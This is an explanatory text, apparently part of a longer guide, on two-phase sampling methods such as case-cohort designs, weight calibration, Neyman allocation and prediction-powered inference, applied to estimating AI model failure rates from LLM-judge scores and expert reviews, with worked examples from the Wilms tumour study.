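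A sample designed for one outcome may be less useful for others. In *Performance of Two-Phase Designs for the Time-to-Event Outcome*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated cohorts of 3,000 people and took the expensive measurement on 100 cases and 100 controls. A design optimised for the outcome had the most statistical power, but its advantage was small when fewer than about 13% of people had the event. The researchers warn that this advantage may disappear for other outcomes, and recommend a stratified case-cohort design when a study has several outcomes.

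### The Wilms tumour data

In the Wilms tumour study, the event is relapse and the expensive measurement is the central laboratory's reading of tumour histology. Lumley uses records of 4,028 children, 571 of whom relapsed. He draws a random subcohort of 668, adds the relapsed children outside it and ignores the central readings of everyone else. That leaves 1,154 children with central readings, of whom 583 did not relapse. Each of those 583 has a weight of 3,457/583, or about 5.9.

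In the full cohort, the log hazard ratio for unfavourable histology is 1.58, with a standard error of 0.09. Children with unfavourable histology relapse at about 4.9 times the rate of other children of the same age and disease stage. The case-cohort sample gives a log hazard ratio of 1.46, with a standard error of 0.15. The corresponding hazard ratio is 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 5.7, which includes the full-cohort estimate. The case-cohort analysis uses 71% fewer central readings.

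A simple random sample of 1,154 children would have included only about 164 relapses, and its standard error would have been about 0.17. The case-cohort design improves on this only modestly because relapse was fairly common, at 14%, and it would gain more with a rarer event.

Borgan and colleagues suggested stratifying the subcohort on a cheap correlate of the expensive measurement to improve the design. In their HIV example, researchers could measure a viral protein cheaply in every patient, then include more patients with high levels in the subcohort, which gets a more accurate but expensive test. In the Wilms data, the correlate is the local hospital's reading. Lumley analyses a second sample, with a subcohort stratified on that reading, and then calibrates its weights to the cohort's total age and to the number of children in every combination of local histology, relapse and stage. The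 table gives log hazard ratios, with standard errors in brackets. The figures for stage are relative to stage 1, the least advanced.

| | Full cohort | Random subcohort | Stratified subcohort | Stratified and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with central readings | 4,028 | 1,154 | 1,062 | 1,062 |
| Unfavourable histology | 1.58 (0.089) | 1.46 (0.145) | 1.60 (0.133) | 1.57 (0.130) |
| Stage 2 | 0.67 (0.122) | 0.69 (0.163) | 0.46 (0.181) | 0.67 (0.143) |
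| Stage 3 | 0.82 (0.121) | 0.63 (0.168) | 0.58 (0.178) | 0.76 (0.142) |
| Stage 4 | 1.15 (0.135) | 1.30 (0.189) | 1.06 (0.205) | 1.27 (0.152) |
| Age, per year | 0.068 (0.015) | 0.046 (0.023) | 0.030 (0.033) | 0.031 (0.033) |

The stratified sample has a smaller standard error for histology than the random sample, despite using 92 fewer central readings, but it is less precise for stage and age. Calibration greatly improves the precision for stage but barely changes it for histology.

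### Why calibration helps stage but not histology

*Inference on Hazard Ratios and Survival Probabilities from Two-Phase Stratified Samples* (Breslow, Lumley and Wellner, 2012) splits the variance of a two-phase estimate into two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if every child had a central reading, and no choice of weights can reduce it. The second comes from having central readings for only some of the children. Subtracting the full-cohort variances in the table from the two-phase ones roughly estimates the second part. By this estimate, calibration removed 67% to 80% of it for the three stage coefficients but only 9% for histology.

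How much matching improves precision depends on how well phase-one data predict each child's influence on a coefficient. A child's influence on the stage coefficients depends mainly on the child's stage and on whether and when the child relapsed, which the researchers know for all 4,028 children. Matching the number of children in each combination of stage and relapse therefore removes most of the random variation that comes from which children are sampled.

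A child's influence on the histology coefficient depends on the central reading, which is missing for most children. The local reading predicts the central reading well, but the stratified sample already uses it, so the weighted counts of children by local histology and relapse match the cohort's before any calibration. Adding the judge's flags changed nothing in the earlier sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs for the same reason. Calibration adds only stage and age, which give little indication of which local readings are wrong. In a slightly different version of the data, with 3,915 children, Breslow and colleagues count 115 tumours that the local hospitals called favourable and the central laboratory called unfavourable. These tumours correspond to the failures that a judge misses.

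Calibrating on a variable known for everyone doesn't always make its coefficient more precise. Lumley calibrates on age, but the standard error of the age coefficient stays at 0.033. A child's influence on that coefficient depends on the combination of age and relapse, and the cohort's total age gives almost no information about that combination. Breslow and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on predicted influences. They use the sampled children to build a model of the central reading, predict the reading for every child, fit the Cox regression to the whole cohort with those predictions, and calculate how much each child influences each coefficient. They then calibrate the weights to the totals of these influences and fit the final regression using only the true central readings.

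Lumley's figures come from one sample, so chance could have played a part. Noma, Misumi and Tanaka (2023), in *Risk Ratio and Risk Difference Estimation in Case-cohort Studies*, drew 10,000 samples from the 3,915 children and calibrated on predicted influences. They estimated the risk of relapse within three years, ignoring its timing. Calibration reduced the standard deviation of the log risk ratio from 0.100 to 0.060 for stage but only from 0.067 to 0.066 for histology, so the contrast between the two was not due to chance.

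Breslow, Lumley and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Whole Cohort in the Analysis of Case-Cohort Data*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an ARIC study of heart disease and two blood markers, C-reactive protein and an enzyme called Lp-PLA2. ARIC researchers typically reported data on only the 10–15% of participants in a substudy, and used the rest only to calculate weights. Ballantyne, Breslow and colleagues (2006) planned the reanalysis in *Reanalysis and simulation of Lp-PLA2/hs-CRP/CHD case-cohort study data*. They expected that using the traditional risk factors of all 12,819 eligible participants would narrow the confidence intervals for both markers, because the markers were correlated with those risk factors.

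The published conclusion was more qualified. Adjusting the weights could "dramatically improve the precision" of hazard ratios for characteristics known for everyone, which were the ones that had been cheap to measure. For characteristics measured only in the substudy, it could help if researchers could predict the missing values reasonably well. These gains require no new measurements, yet Etievant and Gail note that none of the 32 analyses reviewed by Sharp and colleagues used calibration.

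### When failures are already known

Researchers who use a case-cohort design already know each subject's outcome and spend their budget on measuring what might explain it. Evaluators of AI models usually have to pay experts to determine whether an output is a failure in the first place. The design therefore carries over unchanged only when evaluators already know which outputs failed and need experts to find out why.

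Automated tests of computer code provide such a case. Suppose a coding agent attempts 10,000 tasks and fails the tests on 400. The evaluator suspects that ambiguous instructions are a cause, and it takes an experienced programmer to judge whether a task's instructions are ambiguous. Programmers read the instructions for all 400 failed tasks and for a random subcohort of 500, which on average contains 20 failures and 480 successes. Each success in the subcohort has a weight of 9,600/480 = 20. Suppose the programmers find these numbers:

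| | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 160 | 240 |
| Successful tasks in the subcohort | 48 | 432 |
| Successful tasks, weighted | 960 | 8,640 |
| Failure rate, weighted | 14.3% | 2.7% |

The agent fails 5.3 times as often when instructions are ambiguous. The 95% interval is roughly 4.2 to 7.0, reflecting sampling error in the subcohort.

If the programmers had read only the failures, they would have learned that 40% involved ambiguous instructions, but not whether ambiguity makes failure more likely, since 40% of the successful tasks might have been ambiguous too. Reading the subcohort but ignoring the weights would give failure rates of 77% and 36%, a ratio of only 2.2.

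The evaluator doesn't need a Cox regression, because each task either passes or fails. Noma and colleagues provide a method for such outcomes that can adjust for several characteristics at once. They prefer risk ratios to the more common odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference in risk unless the outcome is rare. In the Wilms data, 15% of children relapsed within three years, and unfavourable histology had an odds ratio of 3.7 but a risk ratio of 2.6.

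A language model could also predict, for all 10,000 tasks, whether the instructions are ambiguous. This prediction would serve the same purpose as the local histology reading, and the evaluator could stratify the subcohort on it. The evaluator could expect calibration to improve the estimated effect of ambiguity only if other information also predicted the programmers' judgment. Calibration would help more with the effects of characteristics already on file, such as programming language or task length.

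The programmers should not know which tasks failed, because they may look more closely for ambiguity in those tasks. The comparison also does not prove that ambiguity causes failures. For instance, ambiguous tasks may be more difficult, and the evaluator would have to adjust for difficulty.

Confirmed incidents fit the design less well than failed tests do. Medical researchers look for cases throughout the cohort, but a company may hear only about the incidents that users report, and these may not be typical of all incidents. If business customers report more of their incidents than members of the public do, features typical of business use will look like causes of failure. The unreported incidents in the subcohort do little harm if incidents are rare, because there will be few of them.

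### When flagged outputs are only suspected cases

In the running example, 200 of the 500 outputs the judge flagged are acceptable, and the judge missed 95 failures. An evaluator who treated every flagged output as a case would be studying what makes the judge flag an output, which can differ from what makes an output fail.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs name a drug, and that these outputs fail at the same rate as the others, 3.95%. Drug names make the judge more likely to raise a false alarm, so 160 of its 200 false alarms are in this group. The judge catches 60 of the 79 failures in the group and 240 of the 316 elsewhere.

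| | Names a drug | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged | 220 (11.0%) | 280 (3.5%) |
| Failures | 79 (3.95%) | 316 (3.95%) |

Using flags as cases, the evaluator would conclude that naming a drug triples the risk of failure, when it has no effect.

Experts therefore have to confirm the flagged outputs and look for failures among the unflagged ones. If they read all 500 flagged outputs and a random subcohort of 500, they read about 975 outputs, because about 25 are in both groups. Each unflagged output in the subcohort has a weight of 9,500/475 = 20. This is a good two-phase sample, with a standard error for the failure rate of 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for 975 outputs chosen at random.

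But it lacks the main strength of a case-cohort sample, which is containing every case. Experts find all 300 failures that the judge caught but, on average, only about five of the 95 it missed. After weighting, those five account for almost a quarter of all estimated failures. If the missed failures have a different cause, experts will have only about five examples of it.

### One subcohort for several kinds of failure

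Evaluators usually look for several kinds of failure, and they could use one random subcohort of a model's traffic for all of them, as ARIC did for several diseases. Suppose that three judges screen 10,000 outputs, one for unsafe medical advice, one for invented citations and one for leaks of private data. They flag 500, 200 and 100 outputs respectively, with no output flagged twice. Experts read all 800 flagged outputs and a random subcohort of 500, of which about 460 have no flag, so they read about 1,260 outputs in total. With a separate subcohort of 500 for each kind of failure, they would have to read about 2,100.

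The shared sample is most useful if experts check every output they review for all three kinds of failure. The weights are then the same for every question, with 1 for each flagged output and 9,200/460 = 20 for each sampled output without a flag. To estimate how many outputs contain unsafe advice, the evaluator counts the cases found among all 800 flagged outputs and adds 20 for each case found among the 460 unflagged ones.

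In a study of unsafe advice, each of the 300 outputs flagged for citations or privacy should have a weight of 1, because experts read all of them. If 30 of them contained unsafe advice, treating them as part of the random sample, with a weight of 20, would count them as 600 failures.

A shared subcohort is also useful for problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose users later report that the model has been recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn. If experts have already recorded the subject, the type of user and the clarity of the question for each subcohort output, they only need to record the same details for the reported outputs. The evaluator can then compare the two groups to see what distinguishes the reported outputs. To estimate how common the problem is, experts would have to check the subcohort again, but they can do this repeatedly because reading stored text does not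 use it up, as testing stored blood does.

The saving is large if experts spend most of their time reading a long conversation, since answering two more questions about it takes little extra time. The saving is smaller if each kind of failure needs its own specialist. A doctor may be unable to judge a privacy breach, for example, and the company would then have to pay a lawyer to read the same outputs.

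Sharing a subcohort also makes the errors in the estimates related, which separate subcohorts would avoid. If the shared subcohort happens to contain too many long conversations, every comparison that uses it will be affected. Tailoring the subcohort closely to one judge's scores also makes it less useful for studying other kinds of failure. A reasonable compromise is a simple random subcohort, or one stratified on something broadly relevant such as topic, with extra outputs sampled for any question that needs more precision.

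## How many expert reviews are needed

An evaluator has to decide in advance how many outputs the experts will review. If those outputs are chosen at random, the number needed depends on the precision required, the number of outputs the judge scores, and R², the share of the variance in expert verdicts that the judge's scores predict.

### Matching an expert-only study

Kim starts from an ordinary study with no judge, in which experts read n* outputs. If the experts' verdicts have variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²/n*, so the evaluator can choose n* to give the required standard error.

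In the two-phase study, a judge scores N outputs and experts read a random fraction π of them. The estimate then has variance

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) × [σ² + (1 − π)/π × σ²(1 − R²)]

The first term is the variance that would remain if experts read all N outputs. The second is the penalty for having only a prediction for the others. It grows as experts read a smaller fraction and shrinks as the judge improves. Setting the whole expression equal to σ²/n*, and writing n = πN for the number of reviews, gives

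1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

so the required number of reviews is

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − n*R²/N)

In Kim's example, the evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert reviews, R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs. The formula gives 60/0.93 = 64.5, so 65 reviews are enough.

Scoring more outputs brings the denominator closer to 1, but the number of reviews cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The table gives the number of reviews needed to match 200.

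| Outputs the judge scores | Reviews needed, R² = 0.7 | Reviews needed, R² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 149 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 141 |
| No limit | 60 | 140 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand or so judge scores. After that, only a better judge can save many reviews.

In the running example, where R² is 0.44, halving the standard error of the original expert-only sample would take about 1,060 expert reviews with the judge's 10,000 scores, instead of 1,740 without them. The formula applies to both the failure rate among these 10,000 outputs and the model's overall failure rate, as long as the expert-only study would sample from the same outputs.

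### When judge scores cost money

Suppose that each judge score costs c_J and each expert review costs c_E. The study then costs N(c_J + πc_E). Doubling N at the same review rate doubles the cost and halves the variance, so cost times variance depends only on the rate:

σ² × (c_J + πc_E) × [R² + (1 − R²)/π]

The rate that minimises this product is the cheapest for any required precision. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on π. One is πR²c_E, which rises with the review rate, and the other is (1 − R²)c_J/π, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

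π = √[(c_J/c_E) × (1 − R²)/R²]

The cost, as a fraction of the cost of an equally precise expert-only study, is then

[√(1 − R²) + √(R² × c_J/c_E)]²

If a judge score costs $0.05, an expert review costs $10 and R² is 0.7, the cheapest design sends about 4.6% of scored outputs to experts and costs about 37% as much as using experts alone. Matching the precision of 200 expert-only reviews, which would cost $2,000, takes about 1,440 judge scores and 67 expert reviews, for a total of roughly $740. Scoring 10,000 outputs instead would save another six expert reviews but raise the total to $1,110.

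The evaluator doesn't need to use exactly the best review rate. Halving or doubling it, and adjusting N to keep the same precision, would raise the cost only from 37% to 38%.

The judge's price matters more if the judge has to run code or search the web before scoring. At $1 per output, the best rate is 21% and the study costs 66% as much as one with experts alone. At about $2.90, the saving disappears. If the evaluator also has to pay to generate each output, they should add that cost to c_J when choosing the rate.

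Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a related rule, along with rules for review rates that vary by output. Their best uniform rate is

π = √[(c_J/c_E) × MSE/(σ² − MSE)]

where MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's verdict. If MSE is more than c_E/(c_J + c_E) of the variance of the verdicts, they recommend sending everything to the experts.

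The two rules differ if the evaluator uses raw scores, but agree if the evaluator first converts each score into the best prediction of the verdict, because MSE is then σ²(1 − R²). In the running example, the raw flags have an MSE of 0.0295, so at the same prices the best rate is 13% and the study costs 84% as much as an expert-only one. Replacing the flags with the failure rates of the two groups, 0.60 and 0.01, lowers the best rate to 8% and the cost to 64% of the expert-only study's.

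### A judge no better than the model

An R² of 0.7 may be unrealistic for a judge of the newest models. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

Let b be the model's score, the share of its outputs that experts accept, and let A be the share of outputs on which the judge and the experts agree. The theorem states that

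if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then R² ≤ 0.5

The limit on savings assumes that the expert and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts. It covers every unbiased estimator that uses only these verdicts, not the content of the outputs. It also assumes that the evaluator draws outputs for review independently and at random, rather than choosing them in response to earlier results. Dorner and colleagues state this last assumption explicitly in another version of the paper.

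The model in the running example scores 96.05%, which means 395 failures in 10,000 outputs, so the theorem covers any judge that makes at least 395 mistakes on them. The best such judge flags all 395 failures and 395 acceptable outputs. Its R² is 0.48, which makes each expert review worth about 1.9 reviews done without a judge. Most judges with as many mistakes do much worse. For example, a judge that misses 200 failures and raises 195 false alarms has an R² of 0.23, which makes each review worth only 1.3.

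The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, each review can be worth at most 2/ε. The judge in the running example makes 295 mistakes, so ε is 0.75 and the limit is 2.7, though each review is actually worth 1.8. For yes-or-no verdicts, the R² of 0.7 in Kim's example would require a judge that makes at most 0.6 times as many mistakes as the model.

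The limit can also be far below a factor of two. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and the model is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and accepts the answer. Dorner and colleagues show that R² is then at most 1/9, so using the judge helps no more than having 12.5% more expert labels would.

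A judge that gives probabilities may provide more information than one that gives yes-or-no verdicts. For such judges, the same limit of two has been proved for PPI, though not for every unbiased estimator. The proof requires that the judge's probabilities, once corrected to match the observed frequencies, agree with the experts no more often on average than the model succeeds.

They also calculated the best possible savings in labels on real benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no judging more than doubled the value of a label only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4's judgments never doubled it. The savings were larger when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU instead of yes-or-no answers. They slightly more than doubled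 a label's value for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

Those judges are now old, but the theorem depends on the number of mistakes, not on how new the models are. A judge could beat the theorem's limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues accept this and add that a specialised evaluator with plenty of training data could also beat the limit.

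In safety evaluations, however, even an accurate judge can meet the theorem's condition. If a model gives unsafe advice once in 1,000 answers, a judge that is right 99.8% of the time still makes twice as many mistakes as the model.

### Planning a test

An evaluator may want to detect a difference of a given size, such as a failure rate two points below a limit. The study's power is its chance of doing so. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the number of labels a study needs for a given power.

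For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard error must be no larger than the difference Δ divided by 2.80, the sum of the normal quantiles 1.96 and 0.84. An expert-only study therefore needs

n* = σ² × (2.80/Δ)²

and a study with many judge scores needs about (1 − R²) times as many reviews. If the number of judge scores is limited, Chen and colleagues give an exact formula. It looks different from Kim's because they count reviewed and unreviewed outputs separately, but the answers are the same.

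Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the model in the running example, which fails 3.95% of the time, has a failure rate below a limit of 6%. The difference is 2.05 percentage points, so without the judge, experts would need to read about 710 outputs. With the judge's 10,000 scores, they would need to read about 410.

Small differences between models are much harder to detect. In the earlier comparison, models A and B failed 3.95% and 4.70% of the time. Without a judge, experts would have to read about 11,500 outputs from each model to detect that difference. If only 10,000 outputs from each are available, no judge can make up for the missing ones, because even if experts reviewed every output, the sample would be too small to compare the models' general behaviour.

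Giving both models the same prompts can help. The relevant R² is then between the difference in expert verdicts and the difference in judge scores, and it may be much higher or lower than the R² for either model alone. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this analysis requires experts to read both models' answers to every sampled prompt.

If nobody has measured R², the evaluator can calculate it from the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the expected failure rate p:

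R² = J² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and q is the share of outputs that the judge would flag. For the judge in the running example, R² is 0.57 if 10% of outputs fail, 0.44 at 3.95%, 0.20 at 1% and only 0.03 at 0.1%. The judge's error rates are the same throughout, but false alarms increasingly outnumber the failures it catches.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in one of their three medical case studies, in which a model predicted melanoma from images of skin lesions. The table gives the results for the best predictor in each study.

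| Quantity to estimate | R² | Unlabelled units | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell | 0.98 | 500 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of images showing melanoma | below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. The best model ranked a melanoma above a harmless lesion about 83% of the time, but it saved only 38 labels. In the cell study, the predictions were almost perfect, but there were too few of them. Matching the precision of 785 labelled cells takes at least 785 cells in total, and the plan used 806.

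On held-out data, studies planned this way achieved between 81% and 87% power, slightly above the 80% target. In simulations, the formula overstated power by about 10% with only 20 labels and a highly accurate predictor, and strongly skewed data also caused large errors.

At a failure rate of 3.95%, a random sample of 65 outputs contains two or three failures on average. That is too few for the normal approximation behind these formulas, which is a reason not to apply Kim's figure of 65 reviews to rare failures.

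### When a pilot overstates R-squared

An evaluator usually estimates R² from a pilot, a small preliminary set of expert reviews. If that estimate is too high, the study will have too few reviews. Suppose the evaluator in Kim's example plans for an R² of 0.7, but the true value is 0.5. The 65 reviews and 2,000 judge scores will give the same precision as about 126 expert reviews instead of 200, and confidence intervals will be about 26% wider than planned. The study's final estimate will still be unbiased. Planning for an R² of 0.5 would have required 106 reviews.

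An error of this size can easily happen by chance. If scores and verdicts follow a normal distribution and the true R² is 0.5, 95% of pilots with 30 outputs will give an estimate between roughly 0.2 and 0.7. With 100 outputs, the range is still about 0.35 to 0.63. A pilot for rare failures is even less reliable, since 30 random outputs from the running example would contain only one failure on average.

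Kim gives overfitting and an unrepresentative pilot as further causes. To prevent overfitting, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends tuning the judge on separate data. A pilot is unrepresentative if, for example, half the outputs in its test set are failures but the model of interest fails only 1% of the time. The running example's judge would have an R² of 0.57 on that test set, but only 0.20 on the model's own outputs.

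Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R², or calculating the number of reviews for a range of plausible R² values. An evaluator who can add reviews later could also treat the pilot as the first wave of the study and revise the plan as verdicts arrive.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also advises against using a judge whose R² is below 0.2. This threshold is practical rather than statistical. At $0.05 per score and $10 per review, a judge with an R² of 0.2 would cut costs by about 14%, and any R² above about 0.02 would save some money. But such small savings may not justify the work of building and checking the judge.

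### Using some verdicts to train the judge

The evaluator can also try to raise R² by training the judge on some of the expert verdicts. The evaluator cannot then use those verdicts to correct the judge's scores without cross-fitting. Wang, Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Using Large Language Models with Limited Human Data*, analyse how to divide the verdicts between training and correction.

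If s of the n verdicts go to training, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(Y − Ŷ after training on s verdicts) / (n − s)

Using more verdicts for training lowers both the numerator and the denominator. Wang and colleagues show that training and correction together beat the plain average of all n verdicts only if the trained model's R² exceeds s/n, the share of verdicts used for training. A model trained on 30% of the verdicts must therefore explain more than 30% of their variance.

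Training must improve the judge more to be worthwhile if the evaluator already has a useful one. In the running example, the untrained judge has an R² of 0.44. With the regression estimator, using 50 of the 500 verdicts for training is worthwhile only if it raises R² above 0.49, and using 250 is worthwhile only if it raises R² above 0.72.

To find the best split, Wang and colleagues assume that the residual variance falls along a curve of the form

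as^(−α) + b

where b is the part that no amount of training removes, and a and α describe how much training helps and how quickly. The best s then satisfies

αan × s^(−α−1) = (α + 1)a × s^(−α) + b

If b is zero, the best share for training is α/(α + 1), whatever the number of verdicts. If b is positive, the best share is smaller and shrinks towards zero as n grows, because each further training example helps less.

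In a test on about 120,000 wine reviews, a small language model predicted each critic's rating from the text. The fitted curve had α = 0.21, which limits the training share to about 17%. With 10,000 labelled reviews, the formula put the best share at 10.3%, and the narrowest confidence intervals did occur at about 10%. Above about 60%, the method did worse than averaging all the ratings. Across budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 labels, it needed 45% to 66% fewer labels than the plain average to reach the same accuracy.

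Part of that gain came from training the model to minimise only the variance of its errors, instead of the usual average squared error. Wang and colleagues did this because the correction removes any constant bias. The change lowered the variance of the final estimate by 18% to 54%, compared with ordinary training followed by the same correction.

The rule for the best split is harder to use with a small budget. The paper estimated the curve from 10,000 separate reviews, which did not count towards the budget, and suggests that about 1,000 could be enough. An evaluator with only 500 expert verdicts has too few for that. It would be safer to train on older verdicts, if there are any, or to set aside a small share of the 500 and check that the improvement in R² justifies the reviews used.

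## Which outputs to send to experts

The formulas for the number of expert reviews assume that every output has the same chance of going to an expert. Reviewing some kinds of output at a higher rate than others can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. In the running example, a sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs had a standard error of 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for 500 outputs chosen at random. The equal split was arbitrary, though, and the unflagged outputs accounted for 97% of the variance, which suggests that the experts should have read more of them.

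### Neyman allocation

The best split follows from the variance formula for a stratified sample. Apart from the finite-population correction, which subtracts the same amount whatever the split, stratum h adds Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ to the variance of the estimated total. One more review in that stratum lowers its contribution by about

Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ²

If this figure is higher in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first from the second lowers the total variance. The evaluator can keep improving the split until the figure is the same everywhere, which happens when nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ:

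nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NₕSₕ

A stratum gets more reviews if it is large or its verdicts vary a lot. Neyman published this rule in 1934, and statisticians call it Neyman allocation.

In the running example, the standard deviation of the verdicts is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490 among flagged outputs and √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995 among unflagged ones. Multiplying each by the size of its group gives 245 and 945. The flagged outputs therefore get 245/1,190, or 21%, of the 500 reviews, which is 103, and the unflagged outputs get the other 397. The standard error falls to 0.51 points, and a simple random sample would need about 1,270 reviews to match it.

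| Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Standard error | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 0.64 points | 20 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.55 points | 35 |
| 103 | 397 | 0.51 points | 66 |
| 150 | 350 | 0.52 points | 94 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.60 points | 153 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.94 points | 241 |
| 490 | 10 | 2.99 points | 294 |

The top row shows proportional allocation, in which experts read 5% of each group. It has the same standard error as the regression estimator in a simple random sample, because both methods remove the error that comes from drawing too many or too few flagged outputs.

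The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but a rough guess is usually good enough. An evaluator who guessed that 50% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged ones fail would send experts 79 flagged and 421 unflagged outputs, and get a standard error of 0.52 points. It is dangerous to guess that no unflagged output fails, because the rule would then send none of them to experts and the estimate would omit every failure the judge missed.

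With a large budget, the formula can assign a stratum more reviews than it has outputs. If experts could read 3,000 outputs, it would assign 617 reviews to the 500 flagged ones. The evaluator should then send all 500 to experts and use the other 2,500 reviews for unflagged outputs. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two-Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, describe an exact version of the rule, based on an algorithm by Wright, that keeps within these limits and gives whole numbers. It assigns two reviews to each stratum, then adds the rest one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most.

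### Estimating a rate and finding failures

A very different sample is best for an evaluator who wants examples of failures, perhaps to fix them. A flagged output is 60 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, so experts find the most failures, 300, by reading all 500 flagged outputs. With the sample that gives the lowest standard error, they find only 66, because more than three-quarters of their reviews go to unflagged outputs, and only about four of those outputs fail.

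Neyman allocation sets each group's review rate in proportion to the standard deviation of its verdicts, because the precision of the estimate depends on how unpredictable the verdicts are, not on how many of them are failures. For a failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when failures are rare, so it rises more slowly than the failure rate. The flagged group fails 60 times as often as the unflagged group, but its standard deviation is only about five times as large, so experts should read 21% of the flagged outputs and 4% of the unflagged ones. The unflagged group still gets most of the reviews because it is 19 times as large. If every flagged output were certain to fail, their standard deviation would be zero and Neyman allocation would send none of them to experts, even though every review would find a failure.

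Someone who wants both to estimate the failure rate and to collect failures can use the equal split. It yields more than twice as many failures as Neyman allocation, but its standard error is 0.60 points instead of 0.51.

Another goal is to measure how well the judge agrees with experts. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues propose seven ways of choosing items for this purpose and report up to 41% better precision than random sampling for the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement. A sample that is good for estimating agreement may not suit estimating a failure rate.

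### Finer scores and stratified PPI

Many judges give a score or a probability instead of a flag, which the evaluator can use to form more strata. Suppose the score separates the 9,500 unflagged outputs into 1,000 borderline ones, of which 60 fail, and 8,500 others, of which 35 fail. Neyman allocation then assigns 119 reviews to the flagged outputs, 116 to the borderline ones and 265 to the rest. The standard error falls from 0.51 to 0.44 points. With proportional allocation, the standard error would stay at about 0.63 points even with the extra stratum.

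Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined strata with residual correction in 2024. Their method, StratPPI, estimates a separate tuning coefficient λₕ in each stratum. Since the correction leaves only the residuals to add variance, the best allocation is

nₕ proportional to Nₕ × (standard deviation of Yᵢ − λₕŶᵢ in stratum h)

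The evaluator can't calculate these standard deviations without expert verdicts, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives an output a 10% chance of failing, they calculate the squared residual for each possible verdict and average the two, with a weight of 10% on failing and 90% on passing. The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the judge's confidence is inaccurate.

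With proportional allocation, StratPPI is provably never less precise than PPI++ in large samples. In simulations with two strata, it was no more precise than PPI++ when the judge's errors were alike in both, but much more precise when the judge was more biased or noisier in one. Tests on three real datasets used ten strata. In AttributedQA, people had checked whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the documents it cited. PPI++ made confidence intervals there up to about 20% narrower than human ratings alone did, and StratPPI made them up to about 30% narrower. On Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries, StratPPI with 300 human ratings was about as precise as 600 human ratings alone. Unequal allocation contributed much of the gain on the third dataset, of galaxy images, but less on the two language datasets.

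### Sampling single outputs by expected error

With fine enough scores, the evaluator can set a separate inclusion probability for every output. If outputs enter phase two by independent coin flips, the variance of the weighted difference estimator is

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) × Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)² × (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

where mᵢ is the prediction for output i. The argument behind Neyman allocation applies again, so πᵢ should be proportional to the size of the error, |Yᵢ − mᵢ|. The evaluator doesn't know this before the review, and has to use its typical size given the phase-one data:

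πᵢ proportional to sᵢ, where sᵢ = √E[(Yᵢ − mᵢ)² | phase-one data]

If the judge gives an accurate probability gᵢ that the output fails, and the evaluator uses it as the prediction, then sᵢ = √(gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)). An output with a 50% chance of failing should be about five times as likely to reach an expert as one with a 1% chance.

Compared with a uniform rate and the same predictions, this rule reduces the number of reviews by roughly

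1 − (average of sᵢ)² / (average of sᵢ²)

In the running example, the saving is 34%. The saving depends on how much the judge's reliability varies between outputs, so it is zero if the judge is equally unreliable on all of them. If the outputs fall into two groups and the judge's errors are typically k times as large in one group as in the other, the saving is at most ((k − 1)/(k + 1))², whatever the sizes of the groups. This limit is 11% for k = 2 and 44% for k = 5.

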